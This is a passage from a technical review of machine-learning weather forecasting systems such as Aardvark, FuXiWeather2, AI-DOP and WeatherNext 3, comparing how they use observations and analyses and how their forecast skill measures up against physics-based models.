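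HealDA uses 24 hours of data, and adding a background improved its analysis by only about 10 percent. FuXi Weather uses about eight hours of data from far fewer instruments, and it depends more on a background. Without one, its forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential stayed useful for 8.25 days instead of 9.50, and its errors rose more sharply when satellite data were missing.

Real observations are less regular than those in the calculation, which makes a background more useful, but real forecast models have errors, which make it less useful. The results from FuXiWeather2 don't show whether a background helps overall, because both FuXi versions use one. The improvement between them must have come from other changes, such as the additional observations and the joint training.

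### Uncertainty from observations and from the model

Almeida and colleagues built an ensemble to show how much of Aardvark's forecast uncertainty comes from the observations and how much from the forecast model. They added learned random noise to the encoder and randomly switched off 5 percent of the processor's units at each step. They ran seven forecasts from each of seven versions of the analysis, for a total of 49.

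The forecasts from one analysis differ only because of the processor. The seven group averages differ mainly because of the encoder. The total variance is therefore

variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups.

In a small example, one analysis gives forecasts of 9 and 11 degrees, and another gives 13 and 15. The variance within each group is 2. The group averages, 10 and 14, have a variance of 8, but 1 of that is chance variation from averaging only two forecasts, which leaves 7. The encoder's share is therefore 7 / (7 + 2), or 78 percent.

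For Aardvark, the average shares over six variables were:

| Lead time | Encoder, standing for observations | Processor, standing for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 100% | 0% |
| 1 day | 13% | 87% |
| 10 days | 4% | 96% |

To check the split, the team withheld data from the infrared sounder IASI, the most influential source of observations. The encoder's variance rose by 66 to 84 percent over the first four days, while the processor's changed by at most about 10 percent. The encoder's noise therefore responds to missing observations.

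The encoder's small day-one share in Almeida and colleagues' results is a share of the ensemble's spread, not its error, so it does not necessarily contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that a better emulator hardly improved HealDA's one-day forecasts. At the analysis time, the spread was only 60 percent of what the errors required. The processor was trained to make the total spread realistic, so it probably supplied some of the uncertainty that belonged to the analysis. With a processor trained on analyses without noise, the encoder's day-one share rose to 25 percent. Almeida and colleagues therefore treat their figures for the encoder as minimums.

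Other results from the same study also suggest that the analysis is weak. The CRPS of Aardvark's ensemble was 71 percent worse than ECMWF's on day one, but only 9 to 17 percent worse on day ten. The gap was largest for pressure and geopotential, where Aardvark has no aircraft data or GPS-type signals.

### Tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers

Allen and colleagues show a forecast of one cyclone, Berguitta, in the southern Indian Ocean in January 2018. Aardvark forecast its formation and position well from four days before its peak, but one example is little evidence of average skill, and the grid is too coarse to resolve the storm's core. The first FuXi Weather paper includes Typhoon Doksuri only in a test of the analysis. Raising one microwave reading near the storm by 5 kelvin made the analysed air drier, as expected from physics, with the largest changes downwind.

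Xu and colleagues tested FuXiWeather2's track forecasts on 73 tropical cyclones from July 2023 to June 2024. The average position error was 133 km at three days and 283 km at five, which is 20 and 19 percent lower than the 167 and 348 km for HRES. They report reductions of 25 and 23 percent because they divided by FuXiWeather2's error instead of HRES's. They also call the figures "along-track" errors, a term that normally excludes sideways displacement.

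The test does not show that FuXiWeather2's analysis is better than ECMWF's for cyclones, because emulators that start from ECMWF's analysis also often predict tracks better than the physics-based forecast, as Pangu-Weather did in Guangdong. Running FuXiWeather2's forecast network from both analyses would separate the effect of the analysis from that of the network. The team gives no scores for cyclone intensity.

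There are no published scores for how well either system forecasts atmospheric rivers. FuXiWeather2 looks more promising because its humidity and wind are most accurate in the lower atmosphere, where these rivers carry most of their vapour. Smoothing could still weaken the rivers in its output.

### What the systems still take from physics-based models

Both teams kept physics-based products out of the live inputs. They used calibrated satellite measurements instead of the temperatures and humidities derived from them. HealDA's developers found that these derived values can contain part of a forecast.

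Aardvark's encoder and processor learned from the ERA5 reanalysis, and only its decoder learned directly from station readings. FuXiWeather2 used ERA5 to train both of its networks and to simulate missing satellite data, with real measurements as a second training target. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI shifts the need for physics-based modelling without removing it, because training data and benchmarks would deteriorate along with the physical models. Aardvark and FuXiWeather2 depend on such modelling most directly through reanalysis. AI-DOP and WeatherNext 3 instead feed observations to the forecast model itself.

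## AI-DOP and WeatherNext 3, which feed observations to the forecast model

AI-DOP, ECMWF's experimental system for direct observation prediction, uses no reanalysis even in training, unlike Aardvark and FuXiWeather2. Its developers train it on past observations and score it on how well it predicts later ones, such as the next day's reading from a thermometer or satellite. AI-DOP depends less on conventional assimilation than any other global system in this report.

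In slides from April 2026, ECMWF cites an estimate by George Craig, who co-wrote the butterfly-effect studies, that better forecast models could add one to two days of useful forecast and better starting states could add four to five. An emulator such as the AIFS can gain only the one to two days by itself, because it has what ECMWF calls a "hard dependency on 4D-Var". A system that learns from observations might gain both, which gives ECMWF a practical reason to try one.

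### Learning the weather from observations alone

In ECMWF's newsletter, McNally, Lessig and colleagues reported the first skilful medium-range forecasts made purely from observations. The model was GraphDOP, and the paper that introduced it, *GraphDOP* (2024), describes three parts:

1. **Encoder.** It links each observation from a 12-hour window to the nearest of 40,320 points on an internal grid. The points are about 111 km apart, and each holds 1,024 numbers.
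2. **Processor.** It advances these numbers through the next 12 hours.
3. **Decoder.** For any place and time in those 12 hours, it uses the three nearest grid points to predict what an instrument would measure there.

Training reduces the average of

w (y − ŷ)²

over all the observations in the later window, where y is the real measurement, ŷ is the prediction and w is a weight for the instrument and channel. Nothing in this formula requires the internal numbers to represent temperature or wind. But the network can't predict tomorrow's measurements well unless those numbers somehow record where the weather systems are and how they are moving. In one example, GraphDOP moved a band of frontal cloud from Spain to south-eastern Europe over four days, and satellite images later showed much the same movement.

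The decoder needs only a location and a time, so GraphDOP can make forecasts for a whole grid, including places without instruments. It produced detailed jet streams over the Pacific, where few balloons measure the wind, probably because it had learned from other regions how satellite radiances relate to wind. However, it can predict only quantities that some instrument measures. It forecast the microwave signal of growing Arctic sea ice ten days ahead, but not the ice concentration, because no observation in its training data reported concentration.

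GraphDOP's training data, which covered 2004 to 2021, were not completely independent of physics-based models. The team rejected some surface and upper-air measurements because they differed too much from short forecasts made with the ERA5 system. They hope to drop this check later. They also left out winds derived from cloud movements, because assigning a height to those winds usually requires a model forecast.

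### The real-time prototype

ECMWF now runs AI-DOP every day on live data. The model in this prototype is a version of the AIFS that its developers trained only on observations, which they first placed on a grid. According to ECMWF, it steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows to establish a starting state, and then makes its forecast. In outline,

h_k = G(h_(k−1), y_k), for k = 1 to 5,

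where y_k is the set of observations in window k, h_k is the internal state after that window and G is the network. The forecast starts from h₅.

The longer input addresses a weakness that the GraphDOP team had identified, that 12 hours of data do not contain enough information about how the atmosphere has recently evolved. In the idealised calculation from the previous section, using 30 hours of data instead of 12 raises the share of the available information from 50 to 82 percent and reduces the error in the starting state by about 22 percent. Adding a perfect background would reduce that error by only another 9 percent.

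The prototype uses a limited set of instruments:

- **Satellites:** microwave and infrared sounders, radar measurements of wind at the sea surface, GPS-type signals and winds from cloud movements.
- **Surface:** weather stations, ships and buoys.
- **Upper air:** balloons and aircraft.

The prototype uses cloud-movement winds, which the GraphDOP team had excluded because of their link to model forecasts. If the heights assigned to these winds still come from a physics-based model, a small amount of model information enters the prototype.

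ECMWF runs one version of AI-DOP on a grid of about 100 km and another on a grid of about 30 km, similar to that of the AIFS. New observations become available to the model every ten minutes, and a forecast can be ready within minutes of the latest ones. ECMWF says that hourly or even half-hourly forecasts are possible in principle. This would avoid most of the delay of conventional assimilation but, as with HealDA, would miss the observations that arrive last.

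Conventional assimilation may become more flexible too. ECMWF is developing a form of 4D-Var with windows that can be extended as data arrive, and hopes to eventually offer national weather services more frequent analyses on demand. This would still take much more computing power than AI-DOP.

### Forecast skill against the IFS

The first GraphDOP results, for December 2022 to February 2023, were best near the ground. GraphDOP's one-day forecasts of 2-metre temperature at weather stations had 15 percent less error than the IFS's. At three to five days, GraphDOP was better than the IFS in the tropics and worse in the Northern Hemisphere.

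Several features of the test helped GraphDOP. It used observations from about five hours later than the IFS did, which would reduce the initial error by about 13 percent if errors double every day. The main operational IFS did not yet assimilate 2-metre temperature, which ECMWF added in November 2024. The test also used raw IFS forecasts, and the usual statistical corrections can lower their errors at stations by 10 to 15 percent, about the size of GraphDOP's lead.

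GraphDOP did less well in a second check, against ERA5 across the whole grid. Its temperature error grew rapidly after the third day, while its error at the stations stayed much lower. The team had not explained the difference. The network may have learned the conditions at the stations better than those between them, in which case station scores alone would overstate its skill.

GraphDOP improved during 2025, partly because its developers made it advance in three-hour steps. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, compare the new version with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, using surface and upper-air measurements as the reference:

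| Quantity | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 850 hPa temperature | Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Similar for 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS is better |
| 200 hPa wind and 500 hPa geopotential | Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Similar for 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS is clearly better |
| 2-metre temperature | Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | GraphDOP starts with an error of 1.8 degrees against 2.4, and the two are level by day 4 |
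| 10-metre wind | Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | GraphDOP is better for all ten days |

GraphDOP also did well in the tropics for 850 hPa temperature and 500 hPa geopotential during the first five days. Its errors were larger in winter months, which Boucher and colleagues attribute to less predictable weather and a lack of winter observations, including those of snow. The loss of skill aloft after a day and a half matters for storm tracks, which depend on the steering flow.

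AIFS-DOP, the version based on the AIFS, was trained on about 40 years of observations on a grid of roughly 100 km. *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*, by Rivera (2026), a former forecaster at Spain's weather service, summarises its results for a year of forecasts from 2021 and 2022. AIFS-DOP was competitive with the IFS of that time on several surface and upper-air measures in the medium range, and it did especially well in the tropics.

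Rivera cautions that this does not show that AI-DOP can match today's IFS or that it does equally well for every kind of weather. The AIFS is even harder to match, because it generally beats the IFS when both start from the same analysis. AI-DOP would have to match the AIFS over the same period and against the same observations to show that a centre could give up its analysis without losing accuracy.

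### Hurricane Ian and Storm Boelo

The GraphDOP paper includes a forecast of one tropical cyclone, Hurricane Ian, started from 12 hours of observations on 24 September 2022. For the first three days, the storm's forecast path and fall in central pressure were fairly close to ERA5. But GraphDOP moved the storm much too slowly, so it stayed over western Florida for too long. The forecast waves were too high there and too low east of Florida, consistent with the misplaced winds.

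GraphDOP also produced a calm spot in the middle of the strong winds, which its developers interpret as the eye. They suggest it learned this structure from measurements by instruments dropped into earlier storms. The spot was a single grid cell about 100 km wide, whereas the eye of an intense hurricane is usually only a few tens of kilometres across. The network may have learned that cyclones have calm centres, but this grid is too coarse to show the eye's size or the strength of the winds around it.

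ECMWF's recent example from the live prototype is Storm Boelo, which affected Europe on 24 and 25 October 2026. Rivera reports that three days ahead, AI-DOP represented the storm's structure, winds and inflow of mild air well. Ian and Boelo show that a forecast from observations alone can contain a realistic storm, but two cases can't show how often AI-DOP puts a storm in the right place. Neither case tests its forecasts of atmospheric rivers.

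### Assimilation inside the network

AI-DOP doesn't produce a separate analysis, but it still has to turn 30 hours of scattered measurements into one state from which a forecast can start. Rivera points out that observations still need to be interpreted even when no analysis is produced.

AI-DOP most resembles data assimilation in how it moves from one window to the next. The state h_(k−1) carries information from earlier observations, much as a background does, and the network updates it with new observations. Like FuXiWeather2, AI-DOP learns from examples how much weight to give each source, so nobody can read that weighting directly as they could from stated error covariances.

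There is also some evidence that a separate assimilation step helps. *DAWP* (2025) describes a system that runs a learned form of data assimilation before forecasting satellite measurements. For two channels of a microwave sounder, its average errors at 24 to 36 hours (3.66 and 5.80) were lower than those of the better of two direct prediction methods at 12 to 24 hours (3.84 and 6.14). The assimilation step may therefore add about 12 hours of lead time, although the systems could differ in other ways, and the result covers radiances rather than the weather people experience.

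Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that ECMWF has also used AIFS-DOP to reconstruct a complete state of the atmosphere without a conventional reanalysis. A network trained to predict observations can therefore produce something like an analysis.

### Faulty buoys and changing satellites

AI-DOP might replace 4D-Var, but the same ECMWF software still collects, decodes and organises the observations for both. A further step then converts them into a form AI-DOP's network can use.

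Live data caused problems that the developers had avoided in tests on carefully prepared archives. According to Rivera, some buoys reported pressures that were far too low, and AI-DOP turned them into small depressions that did not exist. To prevent this, the developers compared the reports with an earlier AI-DOP forecast and rejected those that disagreed. Conventional assimilation also checks observations in this way, against its background. AI-DOP's check doesn't need a physics-based model, but a poor forecast could make it reject correct reports of a rapidly deepening storm.

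Missing observations are another difficulty. During GraphDOP's training, the team randomly removed a quarter of the satellite data and half of the conventional data from each window to prevent overfitting, which probably also helped the network cope with missing reports. Unlike these random gaps, the loss of a satellite removes all the data along its path for weeks or permanently. Rivera notes that losing large groups of data can make AI-DOP's forecasts worse, by an amount that depends on which data are missing.

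AI-DOP may have more difficulty using a new satellite than coping with the loss of an existing one. A conventional system can calculate in advance what a new instrument should measure, because its observation operator is based on physics. AI-DOP has to learn this from examples, and GraphDOP's training data contained only four years of measurements from the microwave sounder on the NOAA-20 satellite, although an older satellite carried the same type of instrument. FuXiWeather2's developers made up for a short record by simulating measurements from the ERA5 reanalysis. If ECMWF did the same, AI-DOP's training would no longer be independent of reanalysis.

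Faults can also enter during training. GraphDOP's archive contained several degraded microwave sounder channels, and its developers do not yet know how much stricter quality control would help.

### WeatherNext 3 keeps the analysis

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 is an emulator that uses both observations and the analysis. It takes in two global states from ECMWF's HRES system, six hours apart, and the 12 latest hourly satellite images (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). The images have 11 visible and infrared channels and come from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth. Google also lists the HRES analysis as an input in its guide to the live model.

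Satellite images allow WeatherNext 3 to make a new forecast every hour. At 14:00 UTC, for example, the newest image is from 13:00 and the newest available HRES analysis is from 06:00. WeatherNext 3 takes the two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and adds the images from 08:00 to 13:00. It therefore depends on the physics-based forecast model as well as on assimilation whenever it starts between two analyses.

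Starting the model every hour instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time for rain. This roughly matches the difference in start times, since the latest hourly forecast starts between zero and five hours later than the latest six-hourly one, depending on the time of day. The gain was largest in the first hours of the forecast, when storms can develop too quickly for six-hourly starts to capture.

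WeatherNext 3 also uses observations as some of its training targets. It learns 2-metre temperature and humidity from about 20,000 land stations and from ships and buoys. It learns rain from two satellite-based products, PARDIG and NASA's IMERG. PARDIG is an estimate from a separate AI model trained on radar measurements from space. Like WeatherNext Cyclones, WeatherNext 3 learns from best tracks.

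Its scores for 2024, with CRPS as the measure, show the largest gains where observations replaced analysis values as the target:

| Forecast | Compared with | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air variables, medium range | WeatherNext 2 | About 5%, or 6 hours of lead time |
| 2-metre temperature, short range | WeatherNext 2 | Up to 30% |
| 2-metre temperature, short range | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Up to 40% |
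| Rain, short range, scored against IMERG | WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble | Up to 60% |
| Rain, short range, scored against US radar | WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble | Up to 30% |
| Rain, short range, scored against gauges | WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble | Up to 10% |

The temperature result is stronger evidence than GraphDOP's, because Rasp and colleagues scored it at airport stations left out of training. The 60 percent reduction for rain is less reliable, because they trained the model on IMERG and the reduction was much smaller against gauges. They tested rain only up to 4 mm in six hours, so the results are weak evidence about floods.

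In a six-week comparison in July and August 2026, WeatherNext 3 also beat the ensemble version of the AIFS by about 10 percent for upper-air variables in the first week. Both systems depend on ECMWF's assimilation, so the difference came from how they used the analysis and from the added observations. Rasp and colleagues did not separate the effect of the satellite images from the effects of a larger network and more training data. They take a large improvement in humidity at middle and upper levels as a hint that the images helped. This is plausible because the satellite channels respond strongly to water vapour.

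WeatherNext 3 predicted the track and intensity of tropical cyclones slightly but consistently better than WeatherNext 2, and it improved more on the extent of strong winds one to three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 was already a strong baseline because it is nearly the same model as WeatherNext Cyclones. The WeatherNext 3 ensemble had too little spread in intensity and wind extent, so it would understate the risk of an unusually strong or large storm.

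Training on stations gave early versions strong biases in areas without stations, including the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The team corrected most of this by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random places, with values from ERA5 or HRES. Even the forecasts that learn from stations therefore still get part of their training data from analyses.

Individual forecasts in the ensemble also contain faint hexagonal patterns from the network's internal grid, and their station temperatures can jump from one six-hour step to the next. These faults largely disappear in statistics such as the median of all 64 forecasts, but they could matter to a user who needs one consistent sequence of weather, for example as input to a flood model.

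### ObsCast and regional forecasts without NWP data

Microsoft's ObsCast uses no NWP data in training or live use. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one version for the contiguous United States and another for much of Europe. Both forecast rain and near-ground temperature, humidity and wind in hourly steps up to 18 hours ahead. They cover only land, at a grid spacing of 0.05 degrees (about 5 km).

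In ObsCast, a neural network makes the analysis from observations. The developers hide one station's report and train the network to reconstruct it from nearby stations, satellite images and radar from up to an hour before or after. The trained network can then estimate conditions at every grid point, including those without a station. Zhao and colleagues used it to produce a history of hourly analyses, which served as the training target for a second network that makes the forecasts.

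Only the forecast network runs in live use. It forms its own starting state from the last six hours of observations, including balloon and microwave data from a larger surrounding area, and advances that state in three six-hour steps. Part of the state represents the surface weather, and another 36 fields have no assigned meaning. Like AI-DOP's internal numbers, these fields can hold any information that helps the forecast, such as the winds higher up.

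At US stations withheld from training, ObsCast's analysis had a temperature error 5.9 percent lower than that of NOAA's surface analysis, and a wind error 17.5 percent lower. The forecasts also compared well with physics-based ones, including those from HRRR, NOAA's 3-km regional model:

| Region | Surface temperature, humidity and wind, 1 to 18 hours | Hourly rain |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | Lower errors than HRRR, HRES and the GFS in most cases; HRRR is better for temperature after 14 hours | Better than all three for the first 4 to 8 hours |
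| Europe | Lower errors than HRES and the GFS in most cases; HRES is slightly better for temperature and dew point in the last hours | Better than HRES for light rain for about 5 hours, when scored at stations |

The test used only the first three days of each month in one year, 2023 for the United States and 2024 for Europe. As with GraphDOP, the comparison also favours a network that learned from station reports. For instance, HRRR tends to forecast winds that are too strong at stations, and a simple correction could remove part of ObsCast's lead.

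ObsCast's advantage shrinks with lead time because weather enters from outside the region. At longer lead times, its errors were much larger than HRRR's along the northern border of the United States, where weather systems arrive from Canada. A global model continuously supplies a physics-based regional model with forecasts of conditions at its edges, while ObsCast has only past observations from the surrounding area. ObsCast also doesn't explicitly forecast the upper air and covers no ocean, so it can't follow a hurricane or an atmospheric river before landfall.

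Zhao and colleagues suggest adding forecasts from a global model to improve ObsCast's forecasts for later hours. If that model were the IFS or an emulator such as the AIFS, ObsCast would again depend on a conventional analysis. A global system such as AI-DOP could supply the forecasts without one, if its upper-air forecasts were accurate enough.
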